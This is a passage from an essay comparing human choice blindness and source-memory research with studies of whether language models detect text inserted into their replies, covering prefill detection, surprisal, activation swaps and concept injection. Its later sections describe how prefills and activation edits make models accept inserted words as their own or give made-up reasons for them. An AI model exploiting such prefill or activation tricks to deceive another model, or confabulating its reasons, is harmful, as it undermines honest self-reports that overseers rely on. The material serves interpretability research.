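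In 1978 Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf showed that people remember words better when they generate them from a cue, such as a related word and a first letter, than when they read them. This generation effect gives people a rule of thumb for judging authorship, which is that they would probably remember coming up with a word themselves. Consistent with this, Johnson and her colleagues found that when people wrongly thought a new word had come up earlier, they tended to credit it to someone else.

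The rule fails when people remember an idea but forget where it came from. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy studied this in 1989, under the name cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. People in small groups took turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments. Each person later tried to recall their own contributions, and then to think of new ones that nobody had given. Depending on the task, roughly 3 to 9 per cent of the answers were ones that somebody else had already given, even though the experimenters had told people to avoid this.

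The two later tasks involve different mistakes. A person who lists someone else's "trombone" among their own contributions has misjudged who said it, while a person who offers "trombone" as a new idea may just have forgotten that anyone mentioned it. The first mistake is closer to that of a model that accepts an inserted turn as its own, because only the first is a false claim about who said a word in the conversation.

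Remembering that a word was one's own may depend partly on the same abilities as monitoring one's speech while talking. Subramaniam, Kothare and colleagues (2018), in *Reality Monitoring and Feedback Control of Speech Production Are Related Through Self-Agency*, compared people's performance on a reality-monitoring task with how they responded when they heard their own voice at an altered pitch. They found that the two were related, and interpret this in terms of how well people predict the results of their own actions. But a correlation between two tasks can't establish that one mechanism serves both.

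Recognising one's own speech and remembering who said what draw on different evidence, even if the two abilities are related. While someone is speaking, the brain can use the motor command, the competition between words and the exact timing of the sound. When someone else later asks who said a word, much of that evidence is gone, so people rely on what they remember and what they think they would have said. They can register a mismatch as they speak and still claim the word afterwards, or notice nothing at the time and later work out that the word can't have been theirs. An experimenter who asks only afterwards will miss this difference, whether the speaker is a person or a language model.

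## Choice blindness in people

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) secretly swapped photographs that people had chosen. Unlike a swapped word, which is gone in a fraction of a second, a photograph could be held and looked at while people talked about it. In most cases, people accepted a photograph they had just turned down and explained why they had chosen it. The researchers named this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". A 2026 study extended the method to people who rate chatbot answers and to language models that do the same job.

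### The card trick

The experimenters showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, each photograph hid a card showing the other face. After the person pointed, the experimenter lowered the photographs and slid a hidden card across the table, using a sleeve to cover the chosen photograph. The person picked up the rejected face and explained why they preferred it. The face had been out of sight for about two seconds.

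Each participant had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Some saw pairs of faces that independent raters had judged fairly similar, and others saw less similar pairs. For comparison, participants also explained three choices that the experimenters had not altered.

A swap counted as detected on the spot if the person gave any sign that something had gone wrong. At the end, the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, revealed the trick, and let anyone who thought they had noticed it pick out the swapped photographs. They excluded two people who had seen how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. People detected 46 of these (13 per cent) on the spot. The total was no more than 26 per cent even when it included every detection people claimed afterwards. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a swap.

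### Reasons for a choice they had not made

Johansson and colleagues asked raters to compare people's explanations of choices they had made with their explanations of choices they had not made, without knowing which was which. The raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. People were no more likely to laugh or to have nothing to say after a swap. They did question their own motives more often, but only in 5 per cent of the explanations.

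Some explanations fitted only the face in the person's hand. One person who had chosen a blonde woman, but was holding a photograph of a dark-haired one, said they had picked her for her dark hair. This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Others, such as "she has a nice face", could have applied to either face.

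The lack of a difference between the explanations is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they averaged only 33 characters after real choices and 38 after swaps. That left only a few words in which a difference could show. Johansson and colleagues also raise the possibility that people make up their reasons for real choices, but their data can't settle this because they had no independent way to check those reasons.

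### From faces to pensions

In 2010 Lars Hall and colleagues tested choice blindness in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared two jams and two teas. The shoppers then tried their favourite again and explained why they preferred it. *Magic on the Menu* describes how the jam jars opened at both ends, so the experimenters could swap the jams by turning a jar upside down. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

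Two years later, Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate how far they agreed with moral statements in a survey on a clipboard. When people turned the page, glue on the back of the clipboard pulled off a slip of paper with some of the statements on it, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had agreed that governments should be allowed to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that they should not. People detected about half of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one of the two in their survey. Many then argued for the view they had just rejected.

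Shortly before the Swedish election of 2010, researchers from the same laboratory asked 162 people how they intended to vote and where they stood on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They then secretly changed people's answers to favour the other side. Participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes, and 92 per cent accepted a summary score that put them on the opposite side. Afterwards, 48 per cent were open to voting for either coalition, compared with at most 10 per cent in ordinary polls. The 48 per cent includes people who were undecided from the start, so it overstates the effect of the changes.

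*Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) reports data from 98 people who put together up to five imaginary pension portfolios, each with three to six funds. They then explained each fund as the portfolio appeared on a screen. The experimenters had replaced one fund in the second portfolio with a similar one, and one in the fourth with a fund of very different risk. People detected 24.5 per cent of the similar replacements and 33.8 per cent of the dissimilar ones, or 28.5 per cent overall. The session ended as soon as someone detected a replacement, so the 24 people who detected the similar one never saw the dissimilar one. If all of them would have detected that too, the overall rate would be 37.2 per cent.

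McLaughlin and Somerville also classified 115 explanations that people gave without detecting the swap. Of these, 62 per cent described the fund the person had originally chosen. Only 20 per cent contained a clear confabulation, such as praise for Asian markets from someone who had chosen American and European bonds. The rest were vague or empty. Most people therefore seem to have given their real reasons while the wrong fund was on the screen. They had overlooked one changed line in a list, which is a much less surprising mistake than inventing a reason.

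### Liking what one seems to have chosen

Psychologists have long reported that people like an option more after choosing it. But a choice also reveals what someone already liked, so the older experiments couldn't show that choosing had changed anything. Swaps avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which option the person appears to have chosen.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between paired faces, explained and rated some of their choices, and later chose again from the same pairs. The experimenters sometimes swapped the faces and presented the rejected one as the chosen one. Participants detected about a third of these swaps. Without a swap, they picked the same face again 93 per cent of the time. After a swap, they returned to their original choice only 57 per cent of the time, or 44 per cent if they had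 not detected the swap. At the end, they rated every face individually. Rejected faces averaged 5.2 out of 10 if they had been presented as chosen, and 4.6 otherwise.

The drop from 93 to 57 per cent is better evidence than the 44 per cent, because the experimenters decided at random which choices to swap. They did not control which swaps people detected. Someone who barely prefers one face is probably more likely both to miss a swap and to choose differently next time, even if nothing had been swapped.

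People might also have warmed to the rejected face because they looked at it for longer. In a second experiment, 20 people experienced swaps, while another 20 held one face from each pair for ten seconds, knowing whether it was the one they had chosen. People stuck to their original choice 62 per cent of the time after a swap and 78 per cent after looking at the rejected face without a swap. This difference was barely significant (p < 0.05), and the test treated several choices by the same person as independent. The experiment makes familiarity a less likely explanation without ruling it out.

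Strandberg and colleagues (2018) looked for longer-lasting effects on political attitudes in two experiments, with 140 and 232 people. In the first, people corrected only half of the answers the experimenters had changed. A week later, their attitudes were still closer to the false answers than before, and the shift was larger if they had given arguments for those answers. Giving reasons for an attitude may therefore help to create it. Not every study finds that swaps change preferences. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) cites *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) as an exception.

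### Change blindness and forgetting

People often miss large changes to a scene if something hides the moment of the change. Psychologists call this change blindness, and the card trick relies on it by turning the photographs face down. But in a choice experiment, people have just compared two items and picked one, so they should have paid attention to the features that mattered to them. They also have to give reasons for their choice, so the experiment provides evidence about how people explain themselves as well as what they see.

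The underlying cause could still be the same. People may take in too little of the first face, or never compare it with the second. In an early version of the face experiment with 18 people, Johansson and colleagues tracked eye movements and found that people looked at the faces both before and after choosing. That rules out simple inattention to the photographs, but people can look at a face without remembering much about it.

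Forgetting is another possible explanation for choice blindness, which Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) tested in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. They asked 88 participants to rate the likeability of 20 faces on a ten-point scale. Later they showed participants three of their ratings, each raised or lowered by three points, and participants missed nearly 41 per cent of these changes. After a short interval, they told participants that some ratings had been false and asked for the original ones. Participants gave the false rating in only 3 per cent of cases, and they remembered their original ratings no better when they had detected the change than when they had missed it.

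So people can miss a change even when they can recall what they originally said. But participants knew by the time of the memory test that some ratings were false, so they had reason to distrust the numbers they had seen. Johansson, Hall and Sikström (2008) report in *From change blindness to choice blindness* that people often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice. What people remember choosing may therefore depend partly on whether they have a reason to doubt what they were shown.

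### Noticing without saying so

Someone who receives the wrong photograph may notice but keep quiet to avoid accusing the experimenter of a mistake or a trick. Researchers have checked whether people who want to make a good impression detect fewer swaps. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, say that studies have repeatedly found no such link, whereas Grassi and colleagues call the results mixed.

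Grassi and colleagues ran a more direct test with 41 people, who chose between colour photographs on a computer. In eight of thirty rounds, the computer showed the photograph they had rejected. People looked at it for five seconds before explaining their choice, while an eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. They objected to 56 per cent of the swaps. After the experimenters explained the trick, people looked at a sheet of the pairs and correctly identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. Ten people had never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight admitted they had given reasons for the wrong photograph anyway.

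When 23 people did the same task with black-and-white faces, they objected to about as many swaps (60 per cent) but later identified only 29 per cent of the ones they had let pass. They also wrongly identified about two unswapped pairs each as swapped. Yet their pupils widened after every kind of swap, including those they neither objected to nor later identified.

Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they did not report. The estimate is convincing for the colour photographs, though the researchers concede that people might have worked out some of the swaps afterwards. It is less convincing for the faces, because a wider pupil shows that the brain registered something unexpected, but not that the person knew what it was. These participants may have been more like the people in Fourneret and Jeannerod's experiment, who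 corrected their hand movements for a tilted line they couldn't report.

It is also unclear how many people in the original card trick noticed a mismatch but kept quiet. People who see the wrong picture on a screen can put it down to a computer fault or a wrong key press, but a photograph that someone slides straight across a table can hardly turn into another one. A person who remembers a different face may reasonably conclude that their memory is wrong, much as people who heard the wrong word in their headsets thought they had misspoken.

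People who notice a swap might guess what the experiment is about and change their later choices to please the experimenter. Johansson and colleagues reply that preferences shifted less after detected swaps than after undetected ones. This comparison doesn't answer the objection, because a swap counted as detected only if the person admitted to noticing it. If someone noticed a swap and played along, it would count as undetected.

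### Inferring one's reasons from one's behaviour

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour and offer a plausible reason instead. In one study, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. But the effect of position showed up only across the whole group, so Nisbett and Wilson couldn't tell which shoppers had given a false reason. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presented choice blindness as a way to extend this research. By secretly swapping the item someone chose, an experimenter can sometimes show that a particular person's explanation is false.

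Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the late 1960s, suggests where such reasons come from. Bem proposed that when people have only a weak or unclear inner sense of their attitudes, they infer those attitudes from their behaviour and the situation, as an onlooker would. On this view, someone holding a photograph they apparently chose infers that they found the face attractive, then looks for something attractive about it. In Wegner's theory, people similarly infer that they willed an action.

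Another explanation for the change in preferences is cognitive dissonance, the idea that people adjust their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of a conflict. Johansson and colleagues preferred self-perception mainly because, in a then-unpublished study, people's pupils did not widen after undetected swaps. This suggested that people felt no surprise, and so presumably no conflict. But in 2023 Philip Pärnamets and colleagues reported, apparently from the same study, that pupils widened after unreported swaps too. Grassi and colleagues found the same, so this argument for self-perception no longer works.

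A sceptic can say that people accept swaps because they hardly cared which option they got. Johansson and colleagues answer that indifferent people would not make the same choice 93 per cent of the time. They also point out that if everyone who misses a reversed moral statement has no real opinion, then half of Swedes have no opinions on prominent moral issues. But some choices can be nearly random even if most are stable, and Grassi and colleagues found that people were less likely to report a swap when they had been unsure of their choice.

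Bem meant self-perception theory to apply when the inner evidence is weak, so weak preferences don't count against it. But they limit what choice blindness can show about people in general. Someone may infer a mild preference for one jam because they appear to have chosen it, and still know directly that they can't stand the other.

Vogel and colleagues tested which evidence people use to decide what they chose. In the card trick, the person's hand does what they intend, and only the outcome is wrong. Vogel and colleagues varied both the movement and the outcome in an experiment with 80 people. Two faces appeared on a screen for three seconds before pictures of card backs covered them. People then moved a cursor to where their preferred face had been, and a face reappeared there. They could accept it or press a button to say they preferred the other one. In some rounds, the computer forced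 the cursor to the wrong side.

| Where the cursor went | Face that appeared | How often people rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the person steered it | The one they chose | 1.6% |
| Where the person steered it | The other one | 23% |
| To the wrong side | The other one | 73% |
| To the wrong side | The one they chose | 59% |

The last row shows that people usually rejected the face they wanted if the cursor had gone to the wrong side. They seem to have inferred from the cursor's position that they had selected the wrong face. This fits Bem's theory well, because people relied on what they had apparently done even though the face was in front of them. However, some people may have remembered only which side they wanted, in which case the cursor's position was the best evidence they had.

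Vogel and colleagues see these results as a challenge to comparator models. The results do challenge models that compare the outcome with the goal. But a model that compares predicted with actual feedback explains them better, because the cursor did not go where the person's hand had sent it.

People who miss swaps in these experiments may still have access to their original choices. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped the person recall and describe how they had chosen. With this help, people detected 80 per cent of the swaps. The interview might have made people more suspicious, and describing a choice in detail may have strengthened their memory of it. Even so, people evidently have more information about their choices than they normally use when somebody hands them a photograph and asks why they picked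 it.

### What makes people more likely to notice

People seem to detect more swaps when they take longer to choose. In the 2005 experiment, participants detected more swaps when they had unlimited time, though limits of two and five seconds gave similar results. In the pension study, McLaughlin and Somerville found that each extra minute spent on a portfolio was associated with a detection rate about 4 percentage points higher. The rate was also 8 points higher for each extra correct answer in a short financial quiz, and 6 points lower for each extra fund in the portfolio. These are correlations, and people who take their time may be more careful in other ways too.

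The evidence is mixed on whether people miss more swaps when the faces are similar. In the 2005 experiment, people were no better at detecting swaps between faces that looked less alike. Grassi and colleagues found that people reported fewer swaps between faces of similar attractiveness, but this similarity made no clear difference for colour photographs. The title *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* suggests that facial expression also matters.

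Repetition has a clearer effect. In both experiments by Grassi and colleagues, people became more likely to report swaps as the session went on. With colour photographs, the odds of reporting a swap nearly doubled with each swap. Experiments with many swaps will therefore tend to find higher detection rates than the 2005 experiment, which used only three.

Evidence is mixed on whether people detect more swaps when a choice matters to them. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85 per cent of swaps. In another, people detected almost all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, although longer delays between answer and swap make detection harder. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no such effect. The chance of winning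 money also made no difference in the experiment by Grassi and colleagues, where most participants were already well motivated. In the pension study, people who already had a pension were 25 percentage points less likely to detect a swap. McLaughlin and Somerville suggest that the task may have interested them less.

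## Whether language models compare text with what they predicted

People who overlook a swapped photograph may still remember the face they chose. Similarly, when someone inserts a word into a language model's reply, the model has already computed how likely it was to say each word in its vocabulary. Researchers have looked for signs that models use this prediction to judge who wrote the text, both by measuring the models' activations and by changing them.

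### The same text leaves the same trace

Call the tokens in a conversation so far x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₜ. The activations at position t are a fixed function of those tokens:

activations at t = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

The function a language model computes has no input for where a token came from, so an inserted token produces the same activations as a sampled one. Everything the model generates later depends on these activations and on the random sampling of later tokens. If a reply begins "I'd like a cup of" and the next word is "tea", the model is therefore equally likely to generate text that accepts "tea" as its own whether the word was inserted or sampled. Training can't remove this limit, because it changes the function but adds no input.

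The cache doesn't record origin either. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, points out that a provider can recompute the cache's contents, called keys and values, without making any difference to the model.

There are two exceptions. First, software may process a typed passage all at once but sampled tokens one at a time, which can produce slightly different rounding errors. These differences are tiny, and there is no obvious reason training would teach a model to use them. Second, researchers can alter a model's activations directly without changing the text. This leaves a trace in the activations that isn't in the text, and several experiments depend on it.

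Otherwise, a model has to infer authorship from how well a text fits what it would have written. By Bayes' rule,

odds of "I wrote this" = prior odds × p(text) / q(text)

where p(text) is the probability that the model would have produced the text and q(text) is the probability that the other likely writer would have. This is the same kind of calculation as for the person whose cursor a computer sometimes controls, with words in place of angles. The model computes p as it reads, but it has to guess q. And whereas a bystander has no copy of the mover's motor command, a language model makes predictions at every position, including in the user's messages. Having made a prediction is therefore no evidence that it was the one writing.

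### How surprising is foreign text?

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it beforehand. Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with a probability of one in a million has about 20 bits.

If the sampling routine uses the model's probabilities *p* unchanged, the average surprisal of the model's own tokens is

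Σ p(x) × [−log₂ p(x)] = H(p)

This is the entropy of the prediction, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If someone else chooses the token according to probabilities *q*, the average is

Σ q(x) × [−log₂ p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) measures how varied the other writer's choices are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), measures how far those choices depart from the model's predictions. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. Foreign text is therefore more surprising than the model's own text only if the divergence is larger than H(p) − H(q).

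As an invented example, suppose a model gives "tea" a probability of 1/2 and gives "coffee" and "cocoa" 1/4 each.

| Who chooses the word | H(q) | KL(q‖p) | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1.50 bits | 0 | 1.50 bits |
| Someone who always writes "cocoa" | 0 | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Someone who writes each word equally often | 1.58 bits | 0.08 bits | 1.67 bits |
| Someone who always writes "tea" | 0 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |

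Suppose a model would write "tea" half the time and "coffee" or "cocoa" the other half. Someone who always writes "tea" is writing differently from the model, but their text is on average less surprising to it than its own. A detector that reacted only to high surprisal would miss this text. A better detector would compare each token's surprisal with the entropy of the prediction and notice that the text is too predictable. This comparison fails too if the sampling routine favours likely tokens more than the model's probabilities do. At the strictest setting, which always picks the most likely token, the model would also write "tea" every time.

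Small differences in surprisal can add up over a long passage. Suppose foreign text averages 0.3 bits more surprisal per token than the model's own text, and the surprisal of individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5 bits. If the tokens are independent, the total excess after *n* tokens averages 0.3*n* bits, with a standard deviation of 1.5√*n* bits. The average excess is therefore 0.2√*n* standard deviations, or 0.2 after one token, 1 after 25 and 2 after 100. A cut-off halfway between the two averages would still misclassify about 16 per cent of 100-token passages from each source. The tokens in real text are not independent, so a model might need considerably more of them.

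Wang and colleagues started their models' answers with about 25 words of text. By this calculation, that text would be hard to spot from surprisal alone if it resembled the model's own writing. But a single word can be enough if it is very out of place. For example, "bread" as a response to a sentence about a clock might carry 15 or 20 bits of surprisal.

### More confidence after one's own words

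In *From Simulation to Enaction* (May 2026), Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey measured the entropy of models' predictions on different texts. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But web pages also differ from chat replies in subject, style and format, so authorship may not explain much of this gap.

They made a fairer comparison with five models from different developers. Each model answered the same 20 questions, such as what causes earthquakes, and then read all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If one model wrote more predictable prose, all five should have had the lowest entropy on that model's answers. The pattern was the same when all the models were told to write as a pirate or as a scientist.

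Models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) showed essentially no advantage for their own text, while models with about 70 billion showed a gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats. The paper's abstract reports that entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text across model families and sizes. That ratio can't measure the effect of authorship alone, because the smallest models showed essentially no such effect in the comparison of answers.

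The entropy gap also depends on training. A base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, showed no gap between its own text and other text. OLMo-3's developers release versions from several stages of training, so Asvin G. and Lindsey could see when the gap appears. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, the model had lower entropy on its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse replies, it had lower entropy on its own text in every format. Reinforcement learning then widened the gap. The first two methods don't train a model on replies it has just produced, so models apparently don't need training on their own output to develop the gap.

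Asvin G. and Lindsey call the effect implicit recognition, but that term may be too strong. A model that has learned one way of writing could be more confident whenever it reads text of that kind, without detecting who wrote it. Similarly, people read a familiar genre faster without concluding that they wrote the text.

### A signal for surprise

To find out where this confidence comes from, Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether models react to how surprising each token is. They gave a model a fixed text, added one token that ranged from the most likely choice to much less likely ones, and recorded how the entropy changed. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

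(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Here H and H′ are the entropy before and after the added token, and S is the token's surprisal. The slope *a* measures how strongly the model reacts when a token is more or less surprising than expected, and the constant β is the model's response when the token is exactly as surprising as expected.

The slope was similar for Llama in a chat, Llama reading web text and the base model reading web text. But β was strongly negative in the chat and close to zero for web text, so in the chat Llama became more confident even after a token of ordinary surprisal. This comparison calls for caution because all the chat measurements came from the first token of a reply, and an opening word may constrain what follows more than a word in the middle of a web page.

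They also looked for the surprise signal inside the network. They grouped tokens by surprisal and averaged Llama's activations within each group to get a typical pattern for each level of surprise. Pushing the activations towards a high-surprise pattern raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing them towards a low-surprise pattern lowered it. Patterns made the same way for entropy itself had little effect, since pushing the activations across a range of 0.93 nats changed the actual entropy in chats by only 0.04 nats. Llama's activations therefore contain information about both quantities, but only the surprise patterns had much influence on its predictions.

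This is the closest thing to a comparator that researchers have found in a language model. The network makes a prediction, reads a token, and computes a measure of the mismatch, which changes what it does next. It does this without being asked a question, and in that respect the process could be a counterpart to the feeling of agency. However, a comparator for agency has to do more than register that something unexpected happened, and this signal marks text only as unlikely, not as written by someone else. A user's typing error would presumably set it off, and so would a rare word that the model had sampled itself.

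### A topic settled in advance, and a separate verdict

A model may also have a preference about its whole answer. *From Simulation to Enaction* used eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Over 50 answers to each, Llama kept returning to the same topics much more than the base model did, as if it had settled the topic before writing anything. Asvin G. and Lindsey then began some replies with a specific topic, such as "Haggis is". This beginning fits a request to describe haggis, but usually not the food Llama would have picked for itself. In all eight cases, Llama had higher entropy over the rest of the answer when the beginning followed the open prompt. The base model showed the reverse. (One sentence in the paper gives the result for Llama the wrong way round, but the figure and the section heading agree on the direction.)

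They then asked Llama whether someone had written the start of its reply, using the prompt that tells it there is a 50 per cent chance of this. To see what its verdict depends on, they swapped cached keys and values. For example, Llama wrote its own answer to the open food prompt and would normally have reported, correctly, that nobody had prefilled it. When they replaced the cached activations for the user's message with those from the request to describe haggis, Llama wrongly reported a prefill. They tried the swap at several points in the conversation and could produce such false alarms in all eight domains, but swapping from the first token of the reply worked in only five.

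They also made Llama miss real prefills. In the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When the experimenters swapped in activations from a request that matched the inserted topic, the probability dropped below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The swap worked even after the reply was complete, just before Llama began to assess it. By then Llama had already processed any surprising tokens in the reply. The experimenters also split the effect of the swap into a part that lay along the patterns for surprise and entropy and a part that did not. The part along those patterns left the verdict unchanged, while the rest reproduced the full effect. So the verdict seems to depend on a different signal from the one that changes Llama's confidence. Similarly, people can steer to correct a tilted line without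 being able to report that anything is wrong.

Llama's explanations don't describe this route. One published explanation described a prefilled first sentence as "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". But the swaps changed Llama's verdicts without changing any words in the reply, so the reply's style can't have caused the change.

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the cached activations as the model's stored intention, which it compares with the reply. A simpler reading is that swapping the activations, which came from the user's message, may have changed what the model took the question to be. If the user seems to have asked about haggis, a reply about pizza doesn't fit, whether or not Llama ever planned to discuss haggis. An outside editor could notice this by comparing the question with the answer. The experiment shows that Llama uses cached activations, but it doesn't show whether they record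 what the model meant to say or what the user asked.

### Planting a thought before the word

Lindsey's earlier experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* deals with this problem better, because the question stays the same. It used 50 random pairs, each consisting of a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and a word to put into the model's reply, such as "bread". Models typically responded afterwards that they had not meant to say the word.

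Lindsey used concept injection to test whether models recompute what they would have said or consult what they had already computed. Concept injection adds a vector that represents a known concept to the model's activations. To make the vector for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then added the vector at the positions of the sentence about the clock, without changing its words. If the model worked only from the words, the injection should make no difference.

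It did make a difference. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned "bread" less often after this injection than without one. Two controls narrow down the reason:

- **A different concept.** Injecting the vector for some other word did not have the same effect, so the vector had to match the word in the reply.
- **A later position.** Injecting the matching vector after the reply, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, did not have a similar effect. The vector therefore doesn't simply make the model more inclined to say yes.

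The injection might also have overwritten the model's representation of the sentence. Lindsey checked for this by asking the model to repeat the sentence. In a related experiment, Opus 4.1 could often name an injected word and still copy the sentence exactly when the injection was moderately strong.

When the model accepted "bread", it sometimes made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example, it began to defend the word, then retracted the defense as bizarre. Lindsey did not count such cases as disowning the word, which makes acceptance look somewhat more common. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each answer using at most its first 20 tokens.

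The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of the Claude models Lindsey tested, though many of the others showed it to some degree. This ranking is rough because he reported each model's largest drop over all the layers and strengths he tried, and the largest of many noisy results will tend to be above zero even if the injection does nothing. He partly guarded against this by measuring the drop from whichever control condition had fewer apologies. The models also differed in many aspects of their training, so capability may not explain the ranking.

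A more basic limitation is that all three conditions used inserted words, so they show what can make a model accept an inserted word but not how often it would wrongly disown its own words. A model that apologized for anything odd would appear to be good at detecting prefills.

### What does the model look back at?

Lindsey's experiment shows that Opus 4.1 doesn't rely only on recomputing its answer from the text, because the text never changed. But the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses its earlier prediction. The network predicts the first word of the reply at the position just before it, and Lindsey injected the concept earlier, at the sentence. Later positions may have used the altered activations at the sentence directly, or the concept may have carried forward and changed the prediction itself, so that "bread" was no longer unlikely.

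In the second case, the model's claim is less mistaken than it seems. Although someone else wrote "bread", the injection would have made the model more likely to write it itself. Lindsey could have checked this by comparing the probability of the inserted word with and without the injection.

Lindsey suggests that the comparison might happen in attention heads that he calls concordance heads. An attention head lets one position in the text draw information from earlier ones. It compares a query computed at the current position with a key at each earlier position, and draws most from the positions where the two match best. In a concordance head, the query would represent the word that appeared in the reply, and the key would represent the word the model had been about to say. A good match would indicate that the word was intended. This is a sensible way to build a comparator from ordinary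 attention heads, but Lindsey offers it only as a candidate and did not identify the heads involved.

The injection worked best slightly over halfway through the layers of Opus 4.1. In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought, and the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through. Injecting at that layer had no effect on whether the model accepted a prefilled word. He concludes that models have several narrow mechanisms instead of one general ability to observe themselves. *From Simulation to Enaction* is consistent with this conclusion, since it describes separate routes for confidence and verdicts.

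### Is this Wegner's timing condition?

The results resemble those of "I Spy", in which people claimed a forced stop as their own more strongly if they had heard the toy's name just before it. In Lindsey's experiment, a planted concept counts only if it comes before the word and matches it. These requirements correspond to Wegner's conditions of priority and consistency. The parallel is an interpretation of the two experiments, since Lindsey's paper never mentions Wegner.

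Lindsey's injection does parallel Wegner and Wheatley's planted thought, but this doesn't favour Wegner's theory over the comparator model, because a comparator also needs a prediction that comes before the outcome and matches it. The theories differ over whether the outcome has to match a thought the person is aware of or a prediction that comes from the command itself. Wegner and Wheatley had some evidence that the words in the headphones didn't influence where students moved the cursor, so the planted thought was probably separate from any motor prediction. Lindsey's injection may well have changed the model's prediction along with its "thought". To decide between the theories, an experimenter would have to inject a concept that stays active in the network but leaves the probability of the prefilled word unchanged. If the model still claimed the word as its own, the result would fit Wegner's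 theory better than the comparator model.

The timing evidence is also more limited than in "I Spy", where the word came at four different times. Lindsey compared only one place before the word with one place after it. If the model uses any earlier match, a concept injected ten turns earlier should still make it claim the word. But the effect might instead fade, as it did for students who heard the word half a minute too soon, and Lindsey's comparison doesn't show which would happen. Lindsey also did not vary exclusivity, for instance by telling the model that researchers sometimes edit its replies.

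### Injected thoughts in open models

Outside researchers can't inject vectors into Claude, so they have used open models, whose parameters anyone can download, mostly to repeat Lindsey's experiment on whether models notice an injected thought. Lindsey told models that he might inject a thought about a particular word, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Across 100 trials without an injection, none of the Claude models in public use claimed to have noticed one.

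*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) ran the test on two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama in 4 to 32 per cent. Neither reported one in the trials without an injection. Naming the concept was much harder, and neither model did so more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Three quarters of the wrong concepts Qwen named were "apple".

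Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something is unusual but not what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up a plausible account of it. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, this mechanism can't explain Lindsey's prefill result, which depended on whether the concept matched the word. The difference in layers also suggests that the two tests involve separate mechanisms.

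Some of the reports probably do not reflect detection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where its reports about itself were more frequent, it claimed in 29 per cent of coherent answers to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported an injection into itself at that layer, so allowing for them reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

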